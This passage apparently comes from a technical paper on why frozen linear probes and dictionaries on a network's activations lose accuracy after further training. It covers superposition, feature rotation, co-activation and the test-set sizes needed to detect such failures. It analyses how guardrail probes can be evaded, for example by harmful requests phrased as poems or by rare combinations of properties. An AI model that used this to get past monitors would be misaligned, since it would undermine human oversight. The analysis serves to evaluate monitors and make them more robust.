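A test set with no inputs that contain both features will show perfect recall for the opposite pair. Suppose that feature 2 is present on a fraction $q$ of the positives, independently from one example to the next. The chance that $n$ positives include no miss is $(1-q)^n$. For a 95% chance of at least one miss, this must be at most 0.05, so

$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-q)} \approx \frac{3}{q}$$

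The test needs 299 positives at $q = 1\%$, 2,995 at 0.1%, and about 30,000 at 0.01%. If feature 1 is present on only 1% of inputs and nobody has preselected examples, finding 299 positives takes about 30,000 inputs.

Medical statisticians use the same formula when a small trial finds no side effects. In *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, Carter and Woolson (2004) solve it for the largest rate compatible with seeing no events in $n$ patients, which is $1 - \alpha^{1/n}$ at confidence $1 - \alpha$. They warn against concluding from limited data that a treatment is harmless. For a probe tested on 100 positives without a miss, the 95% upper limit on the miss rate is 3%, three times the rate in the example.

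*Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a paper on drug safety, notes that the shortcut of dividing 3 by the sample size also applies within subgroups. That matters here because all the misses fall in one subgroup, the positives that also contain feature 2. Finding no misses in 300 positives limits the overall miss rate to about 1%. But if the test finds no misses in only ten other positives, chosen for a different property, the exact formula still allows a miss rate of up to 26% among inputs with that property. Someone who knew what feature 2 was could expose the problem with a single input containing both features, but otherwise the test will include that combination only by chance.

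A single miss also doesn't show that the probe has declined, because a real probe misses some positives anyway. Suppose its recall was 95% before the update, and feature 2 now makes it miss 1% of the positives it used to detect, bringing recall to 94.05%. Even if the old recall were known exactly, a one-sided test at the 5% level would need about 3,400 new positives to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop.

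### When the features meet more often in use

All these numbers assume that the two features occur together as often in use as in the test. Let $r$ be the share of inputs with feature 1 that also contain feature 2. For the opposite pair, recall is $1 - r$, regardless of how common each feature is overall. The next table varies $r$, with each feature present in 1% of inputs.

| $r$ | Recall | Accuracy | AUROC | $R^2$ of the frozen score |
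| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 100% | 100% | 1 | −0.01 |
| 1% (independent) | 99% | 99.99% | 0.995 | −0.01 |
| 10% | 90% | 99.9% | 0.950 | −0.01 |
| 30% | 70% | 99.7% | 0.851 | −0.01 |
| 100% | 0% | 99% | 0.5 | −0.01 |

$R^2$, the only measure that the new feature strongly affected, does not change. The frozen score's error is $-f_2$ whether or not feature 1 is present, so the mean squared error depends only on how common feature 2 is.

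For example, feature 1 could be a harmful request and feature 2 a property of poems. If the probe catches every harmful request except those written as poems, and one in a hundred harmful requests in the test set is a poem, its recall on the test set is 99%. If users then discover that poems get past the probe and write 30% of their harmful requests that way, recall in use falls to 70%, even though neither the network nor the probe has changed.

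The case in the first row of the table is the hardest to test for. Toy networks tend to store mutually exclusive features in opposite directions, so the features most likely to end up opposite each other are those that rarely or never occurred together in training. They will also rarely occur together in a test set drawn from the same kind of data. The rule requires $3/r$ positives, where $r$ is the rate at which the features occur together in the test data, so if $r$ is zero, no number of positives will reveal the problem.

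With positive overlap, a rise in co-activation has the opposite effect. False alarms come from inputs with feature 2 alone, so there are none if feature 2 appears only with feature 1. They can arise when features that used to occur together start to occur apart. Prieto and colleagues make a related point about interference that helps reconstruction. The network learns its overlaps from the correlations in its training data, so the interference no longer lines up with the signal on test data with different correlations.

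In *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) tested linear probes on unfamiliar combinations of features. They generated sparse features, compressed them into fewer dimensions with a fixed random matrix, and trained a probe to report whether feature 1 exceeded 0.5. Feature 1 occurred only with features from one half of the remaining set in the training data, and only with features from the other half in the test data. With up to 500 features, the probe's accuracy on the new combinations was 0.83. A sparse coding method, which searches separately on each input for a few directions that add up to the activation, reached 0.92 when it learned the directions from the data and about 0.97 when it was given the true ones.

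The feature directions did not move in this experiment, so the probe lost accuracy only because different features were active together. Interference may not fully explain the loss, because the second half of the features appeared in the training data only when feature 1 was absent, and the probe could learn to treat them as evidence against feature 1. Barin-Pacela and colleagues mention this kind of shortcut. They also note that no public benchmark withholds known combinations of concepts in natural text, so the size of the effect in language models has not been measured.

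### A loss that no decoder can repair

Sparse coding can recover much that a linear probe cannot, but only if different inputs still produce different activations. The triangle shows where this breaks down. Suppose that features 1 and 2 each have a dimension and a third feature arrives in their plane. Feature 1 keeps its direction, feature 2 turns by 30 degrees, and the three directions end up 120 degrees apart. The frozen probe's score for feature 1 is then

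$$v \cdot h = f_1 - \tfrac{1}{2} f_2 - \tfrac{1}{2} f_3$$

Feature 1 alone still scores 1. With one other feature present it scores exactly 1/2, right on the threshold, so the slightest noise decides the outcome. Lowering the threshold to 1/4 would fix these inputs without adding any false alarms. With all three features present the score is 0, and here no threshold helps, because the three directions add up to zero:

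$$w_1 + w_2 + w_3 = 0$$

The input with every feature and the input with none have the same activation. Shi and colleagues use this example to show that some inputs are indistinguishable to every decoder, linear or not. Barin-Pacela and colleagues state formally that the label is then no longer a function of the activation.

Adding the same amount to all three feature values leaves the activation unchanged. A decoder that assumes sparsity picks the smallest nonnegative values that fit, which recovers the features exactly whenever at least one of the three is absent. When all three are present, it subtracts the smallest value from each. For example, it decodes 1, 0.4 and 0.3 as 0.7, 0.1 and 0. If all three values are equal, it returns zero for each, however large they are.

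The opposite pair's misses are the same type of collision, since $h = f_1 - f_2$ is 0 both when the two features are present and when neither is. In the triangle, the collision requires three features to be present instead of two. If they are independent and each is present on 1% of inputs, all three are present on one input in a million, or one in 10,000 of the inputs that contain feature 1. Elhage and colleagues observe that, for equally important and equally sparse features, the combination in which all are present is the best one for a network to give up. A monitor could detect feature 1 on such an input only by reading another layer or text position where the features are still separate.

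## The probed feature itself moves

In the opposite-pair example, the monitored feature's direction $w_1$ stayed in place and every error came from a new neighbour. Further training can also rotate $w_1$, so that the probe loses signal on every input that contains feature 1. The figures below are again calculated from the geometry, not measured in experiments.

### One direction turns away

Let $v$ stay at the original position of $w_1$ while $w_1$ turns by an angle $\theta$, with both vectors of length 1. When feature 1 is present, its contribution to the score is $v \cdot w_1 = \cos\theta$. Keep the threshold at 1/2, assume that no other feature overlaps with $v$, and let the residual noise in the score be normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.1. Then

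$$\text{recall} = \Phi\left(\frac{\cos\theta - 0.5}{0.1}\right), \qquad \text{AUROC} = \Phi\left(\frac{\cos\theta}{0.1\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below $z$. The second formula follows because the difference between a positive's score and a negative's score has mean $\cos\theta$ and standard deviation $0.1\sqrt{2}$. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, derives the same relation for any two classes shaped like equal round clouds. Turning the clouds shrinks the distance between their average scores by $\cos\theta$ and leaves their spread unchanged.

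| Angle | Mean score with feature 1 present | Recall | AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0° | 1.00 | 100% | 1.000 |
| 30° | 0.87 | 99.99% | 1.000 |
| 45° | 0.71 | 98% | 1.000 |
| 60° | 0.50 | 50% | 0.9998 |
| 70° | 0.34 | 6% | 0.992 |

The mean score of known positives falls steadily, but recall hardly changes until the mean nears the threshold. Over the first 45 degrees, the mean drops by 0.29 but recall drops by only two percentage points. Over the next 25 degrees, the mean drops by 0.37 and recall by 92 points. The mean therefore gives a much earlier warning than recall. Ten positives are enough to estimate the mean to within about 0.03, and it has already dropped by 0.13 at 30 degrees.

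AUROC barely changes as the feature rotates. At 70° the probe misses 94% of positives, yet a random positive still outscores a random negative 99.2% of the time. The positives' scores have shrunk towards zero but overlap little with the negatives' scores, so a lower threshold would recover most of the missed positives. At 60°, a threshold of 1/4 brings recall back to 99.4%, with a false-positive rate of 0.6%. At the old threshold, the false-positive rate stays near zero at every angle because inputs without feature 1 score the same as before.

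How far a direction can turn before the probe fails depends mostly on the threshold. Without noise, recall drops from 100% to 0% where $\cos\theta = T$, which is at 37° for a threshold of 0.8. If the threshold is instead set for a 1% false-positive rate, as in Shire and Kim's guardrail probes, it is 0.23 in this example, and recall at 70° is still 86%. With more noise, recall falls more gradually but starts falling at a smaller angle. For a standard deviation of 0.3 and a threshold of 1/2, recall is 95% before any rotation and 75% at 45°. Tsatsos measured rotations of 17° to 35° in updated language models, with almost no change in AUROC. In the toy example with noise of 0.1 and a threshold of 1/2, recall at 35° is still 99.9%.

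If $w_1$ turns into a dimension that no other feature uses, only feature 1's probe loses signal, and a probe refit along the new direction recovers all of it. The gap between the frozen and refit probes then equals the whole loss, whereas in the opposite pair it was zero. But $w_1$ may instead turn towards another dedicated feature with its own frozen probe. That probe's score on feature 1 alone is $\sin\theta$, which reaches 1/2 at 30°. At 45°, both probes flag 98% of the inputs that contain only feature 1. So a moving feature can cause false alarms in another feature's probe at an angle where its own probe still looks perfect, and these may be the first visible sign of the movement.

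### Five probes on a pentagon

In a shared arrangement, the directions are closer together and several of them usually move at once. Take five features whose directions form a regular pentagon, with feature 1 at 0°, feature 2 at 72°, and features 3, 4 and 5 at 144°, 216° and 288°. Each has a probe along its own direction with a threshold of 1/2. All directions have length 1, features are on or off, and there is no noise for now. Each direction has a dot product of 0.309 with its two neighbours and −0.809 with the two directions across from it. These are all the possible scores of probe 1 on inputs with one or two features:

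| Features present | Score of probe 1 | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Feature 1 alone | 1 | correct |
| One neighbour alone | 0.309 | correct |
| One feature from across alone | −0.809 | correct |
| Feature 1 and a neighbour | 1.309 | correct |
| Feature 1 and a feature from across | 0.191 | miss |
| Both neighbours | 0.618 | false alarm |
| A neighbour and a feature from across | −0.5 | correct |
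| Both features from across | −1.618 | correct |

The misses and false alarms come from the same inputs. When features 1 and 3 are both present, their directions sum to a vector of length 0.618 along feature 2. Probes 1 and 3 each score 0.191 and miss their features, while probe 2 scores 0.618 and gives a false alarm. Of the ten possible pairs, the probes read the five neighbouring pairs correctly, but each of the other five produces two misses and one false alarm. If feature values are graded, no decoder can correct this, because the activation is identical to that of feature 2 alone with a value of 0.618.

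These errors occur only when features are active together. If each feature is present on 1% of inputs, recall is about 98% and the false-positive rate is about 0.01%. The errors are also present before any feature has moved.

### Two opposite pairs replace the pentagon

When one feature becomes rare enough, the toy model's best arrangement changes from the pentagon to two opposite pairs. Suppose a network makes this change and drops feature 1. It can do so with little movement if features 2 and 5 turn by 27°, to 45° and 315°, and features 3 and 4 turn by 9°, to 135° and 225°. Feature 2 is then opposite feature 4, and feature 3 opposite feature 5. The old probes stay at 0°, 72°, 144°, 216° and 288°. The table gives their scores on inputs with a single feature, before and after the change.

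| Frozen probe | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Feature 4 | Feature 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Probe 1 | 1 → 0 | 0.309 → 0.707 | −0.809 → −0.707 | −0.809 → −0.707 | 0.309 → 0.707 |
| Probe 2 | 0.309 → 0 | 1 → 0.891 | 0.309 → 0.454 | −0.809 → −0.891 | −0.809 → −0.454 |
| Probe 3 | −0.809 → 0 | 0.309 → −0.156 | 1 → 0.988 | 0.309 → 0.156 | −0.809 → −0.988 |

Probe 1 no longer responds to its own feature at all, but feature 2 or feature 5 alone triggers it. Probe 2's output is now 0.891 for its own feature and 0.454 for the nearest rival, so the gap has shrunk from 0.691 to 0.437, and the rival is only 0.046 below the threshold. For probe 3, the gap has grown to 0.832. Probe 4 mirrors probe 3, and probe 5 mirrors probe 2.

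Turning the scores into error rates requires adding back the noise of 0.1. We assume that features 2 to 5 are each present on 1% of inputs and feature 1 on 0.2%. Feature 1 has to be about that rare for the two pairs to have the lower loss.

| Frozen probe | Recall | False-positive rate | AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Probe 1 | 98.0% → 1.9% | 0.06% → 1.9% | 0.998 → 0.5 |
| Probes 2 and 5 | 98.0% → 98.3% | 0.03% → 0.32% | 0.998 → 0.995 |
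| Probes 3 and 4 | 98.8% → 99.0% | 0.06% → under 0.001% | 0.999 → 0.995 |

Almost any check would expose the failure of probe 1. On a test set with five positives, the probe would most likely miss all five. It also flags 1.9% of all inputs instead of 0.26%, so counting flags would reveal the failure even without labels. Refitting the probe can't help, because the activation no longer holds any information about feature 1.

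The damage to probes 2 and 5 is harder to see. Their recall rises slightly, and their AUROC falls by 0.003. Their false-positive rate has risen ninefold, but it is still so low that a test needs about 950 negatives to have a 95% chance of showing even one false alarm. Nearly all of probe 2's false alarms come from inputs on which feature 3 is the only active feature of the four that survive, and the probe now flags about a third of those inputs. If such inputs became ten times as common, so would the false alarms, roughly. Refitting does help here, because a probe placed along feature 2's new direction removes practically all of these false alarms.

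Probes 3 and 4 are unchanged, and both of their error rates have improved, but their AUROC has fallen. In the pentagon, an input with features 3 and 5 gave probe 3 a score of 0.191, which was a miss but still ranked above most negatives. Now the two features cancel exactly, and the input scores 0, like an input with no features. Both scores are misses, so they affect recall equally, but the lower score reduces AUROC. As a result, AUROC falls at least as much for probes 3 and 4, which improved at their threshold, as for probes 2 and 5, which now raise more false alarms.

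As in the pentagon, probes 2 to 5 miss their features only when another feature is also active. The remaining misses affect 1% to 2% of the positives and involve only particular pairs of features. Probe 3 used to miss its feature whenever feature 1 or 5 was also present, and now only feature 5 has that effect.

Giving every direction a length of 1 is a simplification. Chen and colleagues calculate that, in the sparse limit, each direction has a length of 1.170 in the pentagon and 1 in the two opposite pairs. Elhage and colleagues explain that the pentagon's directions are longer because its biases are negative. A negative bias cuts off small positive interference but also removes some of the signal, and the extra length makes up for that loss. With these lengths, a probe fitted in the pentagon would have a threshold of about 0.585, half the length of a direction there. The failures after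 the change rank in the same order as they do with lengths of 1, but probe 2 flags 9% of the inputs that contain only feature 3 instead of a third. Probe 1 still flags 89% of those that contain only feature 2.

### The same arrangement at another angle

The positions 45°, 135°, 225° and 315° were arbitrary, since rotating both pairs together by any angle would leave the toy model's loss unchanged. Suppose both pairs end up 27° further round, with features 2 to 5 at 72°, 162°, 252° and 342°. Probe 2 now fits its feature perfectly, but probe 5 responds more strongly to feature 4 (0.809) than to its own feature (0.588). Probe 4 now raises false alarms on feature 3 alone. The network has the same overlaps, outputs and loss as in the previous example, but the frozen probes make quite different errors.

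The reason is the toy model's rotation symmetry. Applying an orthogonal matrix $O$ (a rotation, possibly with a reflection) to every direction leaves $W^T W$, and so every output, unchanged:

$$(OW)^T(OW) = W^T O^T O\, W = W^T W$$

Chen and colleagues note the same symmetry in their exact loss, so every solution in two dimensions belongs to a continuous family of rotated copies. A space of $m$ dimensions has $m(m-1)/2$ independent rotations, or about 8.4 million for a layer of width 4,096. Elhage and colleagues rotated their solutions into line with one another before plotting them. This is reasonable for comparing shapes, but it removes the differences in orientation that matter to a frozen probe.

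Rotating all the features together can break every probe without changing the superposition. If the whole pentagon rotates by 72°, feature 5 moves to feature 1's old position, feature 1 moves to feature 2's, and so on. Each probe then reads its neighbour's feature, with the same scores as before. If the features are equally common, each probe still flags the same share of inputs, so counting flags doesn't reveal the problem. A test on labelled data would reveal it immediately, because nearly all inputs that contain a probe's original feature now score 0.309 or less on that probe.

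Superposition still matters because it determines how far the features can rotate before the probes give false alarms. With two dedicated features in a plane, both must rotate together by 30° before one sets off the other's probe. In the pentagon, neighbours start 72° apart instead of 90°, so a 12° rotation is enough. At that point each probe still scores 0.978 on its own feature, so recall on single features is intact even though false alarms are about to appear. A network can therefore have as much superposition after an update as before, and its frozen probes can still fail because the update rotated features that superposition had already placed close together.

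If all activations rotate in the same way, refitting the probe can restore its original scores. When each activation $h$ becomes $Oh$, where $O$ is the rotation, the probe $Ov$ gives the old score on every input because $(Ov) \cdot (Oh) = v \cdot h$. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, Lee and Kondor (2026) prove a more general version for a network's last layer. Suppose two models have identical output scores on every input, their activations span the whole space, and both output matrices have full rank. Then one model's activations are an invertible linear transformation of the other's, and any probe on the first model has a counterpart that gives identical scores on the second. The counterpart must be free to use every direction. When Lee and Kondor changed the coordinates of an activation, full quadratic probes transformed to match gave the same scores to machine precision, while probes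 limited to a few products of coordinates failed.

An invertible transformation can stretch or shear as well as rotate. Suppose two dedicated features lie at right angles, and an update leaves $w_1$ alone but tilts $w_2$ until their dot product is 0.6, while the following weights adjust to keep the network's outputs the same. The frozen probe for feature 1 now scores 0.6 on feature 2 alone and gives a false positive. The later layers can still separate the two features perfectly because they occupy two dimensions, even though the probe's error looks like interference from a newly shared dimension. This can't happen in the toy model, which uses the same matrix to compress and to reconstruct. Most networks have no such constraint, so even a measured increase in overlap need not mean that more features are sharing the same dimensions.

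A frozen probe's failure is therefore weak evidence of superposition. It is more informative if a refit probe, which can use every dimension, has also become worse, because an invertible transformation of the old activations cannot fully explain that. The features may have begun to share dimensions, or the network may have dropped one of them, as with feature 1 above. The earlier layers may also have stopped computing it.

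### Whether training would rotate anything

The loss is the same at every angle, so the average gradient doesn't rotate the directions, but random noise in training can. *Stochastic Gradient Descent-Induced Drift of Representation in a Two-Layer Neural Network* (Pashakhanloo and Koulakov, 2023) analyses a linear network that learns to reproduce its input from one example at a time. After the network has converged, each example still changes the weights slightly. Later training corrects changes that raise the average loss, but changes along the set of equally good solutions accumulate as a random walk, which rotates the hidden activations rigidly around the origin. The activations for inputs that the network sees more often drift more slowly.

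Pashakhanloo (2025), in *Contribution of task-irrelevant stimuli to drift of neural representations*, extends the analysis to several networks, including a linear autoencoder with a narrow hidden layer, which is close to the toy model without its ReLU and bias. The noise that drives the rotation comes from the parts of the input that the network has learned to ignore. Rotation gets faster as those parts become more varied or more numerous, and it stops if there are none. The rate per training step also grows with the cube of the learning rate, so at half the learning rate, the same rotation takes about eight times as many steps.

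If the same mechanism operates in ReLU networks, a network that drops many features should rotate faster than one that keeps them all. This is a guess, because linear networks do not use superposition and neither analysis covers networks that do. Fine-tuning tends to use small learning rates and few steps, which would leave little time for this kind of random walk. A large rotation after fine-tuning would then more likely come from what the network learned than from drift.

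The layer a probe reads also affects how freely its feature can rotate. In the toy model, features can rotate without changing the output because the next matrix multiplies $h$ directly. When Elhage and colleagues applied a ReLU to the hidden layer itself, the feature directions lined up with individual neurons in structured ways, since an arbitrary rotation would now change the output. They compare the version without the hidden ReLU to a transformer's residual stream, the running sum to which each layer adds its output. Probes commonly read the residual stream, as Tsatsos's do, and this is where the architecture does the least to keep feature directions fixed.

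*Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) uses probe-feature alignment to measure how strongly a fixed readout relies on each feature in networks trained on one task after another. In the toy model, the corresponding quantity is $v \cdot w_i$. Alignment and dimensionality cannot substitute for each other. Rotating the whole pentagon by 30° lowers the alignment from 1 to 0.87 for all five features but leaves each feature's dimensionality at 2/5. The change to two opposite pairs lowers the alignment of feature 3 only to 0.988 but raises its dimensionality from 2/5 to 1/2.

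## From two dimensions to thousands

The examples so far have one or two dimensions, whereas the layers that probes read in language models have thousands. In a small space, one neighbour can have an overlap of −0.8 or −1, so a single co-activation is enough to cause an error. A wide layer can keep every pair of directions almost orthogonal even when it stores many more features than it has dimensions. Errors then usually require many features to be active at once, which changes which inputs are at risk and how the damage shows up in the usual scores.

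### The sum of many small overlaps

Suppose a feature starts out dedicated in a layer with 4,096 dimensions, and its probe again has $v = w_1$ and a threshold of 1/2. Further training then fills the layer with other features that have random directions, also of length 1. The overlap between two random directions in $m$ dimensions averages zero and has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{m}$, which is 1/64 here, or about 0.016. Even among a million features, the largest overlap between any two would be about 0.11. A single co-active feature would therefore change the score by much less than the margin of 1/2 between the score and the threshold.

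If $s$ other features are active, each with a value of 1, the interference is a sum of $s$ random overlaps and is roughly normal, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{s/m}$. The probe misses its feature if the interference is below −1/2 and raises a false alarm if it is above 1/2, so the two error rates are equal. The last column is for a probed feature that is present on 1% of inputs.

| Other active features | Spread of the interference | Error rate | AUROC | Share of flags that are false |
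| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | 0.11 | 0.0003% | 1.000 | 0.03% |
| 100 | 0.16 | 0.07% | 1.000 | 6% |
| 200 | 0.22 | 1.2% | 0.999 | 54% |
| 400 | 0.31 | 5.5% | 0.988 | 85% |

The probe errs on about three inputs in a million with 50 active features and on about 5% with 400. At 400, most of its flags are false, yet its AUROC is still 0.988. Vompa (2026), in *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition*, tested the normal approximation behind this kind of calculation in simulations with up to 24 active features in up to 512 dimensions, running 40,000 random trials per setting. The approximation was close to the observed failure rate in settings where failures were rare.

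An average over a test set can hide the lower accuracy in the last row. If 1% of inputs have 400 active features and the rest have 50, accuracy is 99.95% overall but 94.5% on that 1%.

Refitting helps less as the number of features grows. If each feature is present on 1% of inputs and 400 are active at once, there are 40,000 features in total, or about ten per dimension. Shi and colleagues give $m/n$ as the upper limit on the average $R^2$ of linear readouts, where $n$ is the number of features. Here that limit is about 0.10. If the directions are spread evenly through the space, the readouts that reach it are the features' own directions multiplied by $m/n$. Refitting therefore raises $R^2$ from about −8 to 0.10 but, as with the opposite pair, leaves AUROC unchanged.

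The table assumes that every active feature has a value of 1. More generally, the spread is $\sqrt{\sum_j f_j^2/m}$, so one feature with a value of 20 adds as much as 400 features with a value of 1. At a value of 32, one feature with a typical overlap could reduce the margin to zero by itself. This may matter in practice, because Vompa found that feature values estimated from the language model Qwen3-4B fall off steeply from a few extreme outliers.

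Many language models also rescale each activation to a fixed length before the next layer reads it. Vompa points out that this changes the signal and the interference by the same factor, so their ratio stays the same, but a frozen threshold does not change with them. The sum of $s$ nearly orthogonal directions has a length of about $\sqrt{s}$, so each feature's contribution to a rescaled activation shrinks as more features become active. Suppose a probe reads rescaled activations and its threshold is half the signal found on inputs with 50 active features. On inputs with 400, the signal is only 0.35 times as large, and recall drops to about 9%, while the false-positive rate stays at three in a million. The signal would shrink just as much if every feature had a dedicated dimension, so low recall on inputs with many active features is not in itself evidence of superposition.

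### Thirty-two overlaps with the same sign

Random overlaps largely cancel because about half are positive and half negative, so the typical size of their sum grows only with the square root of the number of active features. If the overlaps all have the same sign, their sum grows in proportion to that number. With a typical overlap of 1/64, about 32 active features whose overlaps share a sign are enough to use up the margin of 1/2. For a layer of width $m$, it takes about $\sqrt{m}/2$ such features, so quadrupling the width only doubles this number.

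The chance that 32 random overlaps are all negative is about one in four billion. But fewer features can make a probe fail if their overlaps are larger than average. Among 100,000 random directions, the eight largest positive overlaps with a given probe add up to about 1/2. The same probe can therefore work almost every time with 50 random features and still fail with those eight.

The inputs at risk are therefore unusual contexts rather than unusual pairs. In the earlier example, writing a harmful request as a poem was enough to defeat the probe. In a wide layer, a request might get past the probe only if it combines several properties, such as being a clause in a Portuguese shipping contract laid out as a table. Each property activates several features that lower the score slightly, and the probe could still catch the request if any one property were absent. Testing the properties one at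 a time would therefore not reveal the problem.

### Guarantees for every input and for a given input

How wide would a layer have to be to rule out such failures completely? Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, answer this for linear readouts. They require every feature's readout to be within $\epsilon$ of the true value on every input with at most $k$ active features, whichever features those are, with values between −1 and 1. Up to constant factors, which may depend on $\epsilon$ in the lower bound,

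$$m = O\left(\frac{k^2 \log n}{\epsilon^2}\right) \text{ is enough}, \qquad m = \Omega_\epsilon\left(\frac{k^2}{\log k}\,\log\frac{n}{k}\right) \text{ is necessary}$$

The number of features can grow exponentially with the width, but the width must grow almost as fast as the square of the number of active features. The first bound follows from choosing the feature directions at random. If all overlaps are smaller than $\epsilon/k$, any $k$ of them add up to less than $\epsilon$, even if they all have the same sign.

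The proof of the second bound shows that any layer that is too narrow has inputs like the ones above. The dot products of all $n$ probes with all $n$ feature directions form a matrix whose rank is at most $m$. Noga Alon showed that a matrix with ones on its diagonal and only tiny entries elsewhere must have a high rank. So if $m$ is too small, every sufficiently large group of features includes a pair in which one feature interferes with the other's probe by more than $\epsilon/k$. A counting argument from graph theory then shows that at least one probe has $2k$ such interfering features. At least $k$ of them interfere with the same sign, and when those $k$ are active together, the error exceeds $\epsilon$.

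Garg and colleagues prove the same lower bound for features that are on or off and probes that each have their own threshold. The bound holds for any choice of probes, so refitting them cannot avoid it, and neither can adding a bias and a ReLU. The required width is quadratic because the features are read linearly. A decoder that searches for the sparsest combination of directions that produces each activation can be right on every input with a width of about $k\log(n/k)$.

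Vompa asks for less from the linear readouts. Choose a set of $k$ active features first, then draw all the directions at random. Without residual noise, all $n$ readouts are within $\epsilon$ of the true values with probability at least $1 - \delta$ if

$$m \ge \frac{2k}{\epsilon^2}\,\ln\frac{2n}{\delta}$$

This width grows with $k$ instead of $k^2$ because overlaps of random sign mostly cancel. The table uses the constants in the two proofs to compare the widths they give for 100,000 features, a tolerance of 1/2 and $\delta$ = 1%. The widths in both columns are sufficient, but smaller ones might also work.

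| Active features | Width for every combination | Width for a given combination, with 99% probability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 2,900 | 540 |
| 30 | 166,000 | 4,000 |
| 50 | 461,000 | 6,700 |
| 400 | 29 million | 54,000 |

A layer of width 4,096 can therefore guarantee correct readouts for every combination of up to four features, and it can give correct readouts with 99% probability for a given combination of up to 30. Between these limits, the probes are reliable on typical inputs but are not guaranteed to be correct on the rest. For example, eight well-chosen features can make a typical probe in such a layer fail. A layer with random directions would have to be roughly 50,000 dimensions wide for the probe to read every combination of 30 features correctly.

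The 99% figure applies to all 100,000 readouts at once, which is much stricter than requiring one probe to be correct. With 50 active features, a particular probe errs three times in a million, but 100,000 probes together make about 0.3 errors per input, and at least one probe is wrong on roughly a quarter of inputs. Most of these errors matter only to someone who reads every feature rather than monitoring a single property.

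Neither guarantee applies directly to a trained network. Shi and colleagues note that the lower bound of Garg and colleagues holds only when $k$ is at most on the order of $\log n$. That bound also has an unspecified constant, so it shows how the required width grows but can't be used to calculate the width a particular layer needs. The upper bound shows that suitable directions exist but doesn't show that training finds them.

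Vompa's probability is taken over random draws of the directions as well as the feature values. A trained layer has one fixed set of directions, so if all active features have a value of 1, a given combination either always produces an error or never does. Reading the 99% as a share of inputs also requires assuming that which features are active together is unrelated to how much their directions overlap. Training affects both, and Vompa calls the connection to language models speculative.

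### Why trained directions may differ from random ones

Training cannot reduce total overlap much below that of random directions. Shi and colleagues give a lower bound for $n$ features represented by directions of length 1 in $m$ dimensions. On average, a feature's squared overlaps with all the others must add up to at least $(n-m)/m$. For 100,000 features in 4,096 dimensions, this is 23.4, while random directions give 24.4. A trained layer can therefore do substantially better than a random one only by choosing which features overlap, and with which sign.

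One option is to put features into small blocks that are orthogonal to each other, as the toy networks did. Elhage and colleagues suggest that those networks may favour blocks because interference from many features at once would be very harmful. Each feature then has a few strong overlaps instead of many weak ones, so its probe fails on particular pairs. But small blocks don't hold enough features. A pentagon stores 2.5 features per dimension, while fitting 100,000 features into 4,096 dimensions requires about 24 per dimension. A layer this crowded must spread its overlaps more widely.

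Another way is to keep features that often occur together orthogonal, as toy networks do when there is room. A wide layer has room for many such groups, each with up to 4,096 mutually orthogonal features, as long as features in different groups can overlap. Suppose 320 of 400 active features belong to the probed feature's group. If they are exactly orthogonal to the probed feature, only the other 80 interfere, and the error rate falls from 5.5% to about 0.02%. If they are only nearly orthogonal, the benefit is somewhat smaller. On an input whose 400 features all come from other groups, the error rate is still 5.5%. The probe therefore improves on ordinary text but not on unfamiliar mixtures, so a test on ordinary text would be even more misleading.

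Features that cluster by meaning have the opposite effect, because their overlaps tend to share a sign. Suppose an update moves related features slightly closer to the probed feature, so that their average overlap with the frozen probe becomes 0.01. This is smaller than a typical random overlap and would go unnoticed in any one pair. But if 50 of these features are active without the probed one, they raise the score by 1/2 on average and cause a false alarm on about half of such inputs.

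Clusters do not always add up like this. In the networks that Prieto and colleagues trained on words from Wikipedia, the directions for the months form a circle, so some months raise the reconstruction of "Christmas" and others lower it. Their contributions almost cancel when all twelve months are present, but they would not cancel in a text that mentions only the months close to December. Overlap also differs between groups in the same network. As Prieto and colleagues made the layer wider, the months became nearly orthogonal while the Roman numerals still overlapped, so an average overlap for the whole layer would not identify the probes at risk.

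Helpful interference creates a different kind of exposure. Prieto and colleagues work out the simplest case, a linear network wide enough to capture all the variation in its data. There the interference with feature $i$ is exactly

$$\sum_{j \neq i} (w_i \cdot w_j)\,f_j = (1 - \lVert w_i \rVert^2)\,f_i$$

A feature whose direction has a squared length of 0.3 contributes 0.3 of its own score, and the features that usually accompany it contribute the other 0.7. A probe along this direction with a threshold of 1/2 works perfectly on familiar data, but if the feature appears alone, the score is only 0.3 and the probe misses it. Vompa gives "Christmas in July" as an example of a combination in which a feature appears without its usual companions. The probe can fail on such an input even when very few features are active, whereas the random-direction calculation implies that the risk comes from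 inputs with many active features.

Clustering does much less harm to a probe fitted after the clusters have formed, because fitting allows the probe to tilt. Garg and colleagues construct features whose directions are almost parallel because they all share one large component, yet linear probes can still read every feature accurately.

However, tilting makes a frozen probe more sensitive to new features. A probe at 60 degrees to its feature needs a length of 2 to give that feature a score of 1, which doubles its typical overlap with any random direction added later. With 50 new features active, its error rate is 1.2%, compared with three in a million for a probe aligned with the feature. Both probes could have scored perfectly before those features were added.

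There is little evidence about how random the directions in language models are. Shi and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Liu and colleagues that treated each token (a word or part of a word) as a feature in the output layers of openly available models. If the directions are roughly random, with squared overlaps that average $1/m$, Liu and colleagues predict that loss falls in proportion to $1/m$. Across models of different widths, they found that it falls with an exponent of 0.91 ± 0.04, close to the predicted 1. Shi and colleagues caution that this does not establish why the loss falls. Even if the squared overlaps do average $1/m$, we would still not know whether features that occur together overlap with the same sign, which matters most for a frozen probe.

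## What a frozen dictionary reports

Each latent of a frozen dictionary works like a frozen probe, so all the errors described so far can occur in it. But a dictionary also reconstructs the activation, and measuring the distance between the activation and its reconstruction requires no labelled inputs. A frozen probe has no comparable check. A small reconstruction error means that the dictionary's directions still add up to roughly the activation, but individual latents may no longer read the features they were named after.

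### Two toy dictionaries

Suppose that someone fits a dictionary while every feature in a layer is dedicated. Its directions $d_1, d_2, \dots$ match the feature directions, so they have length 1 and are orthogonal to each other. Leaving out the biases, the dictionary computes

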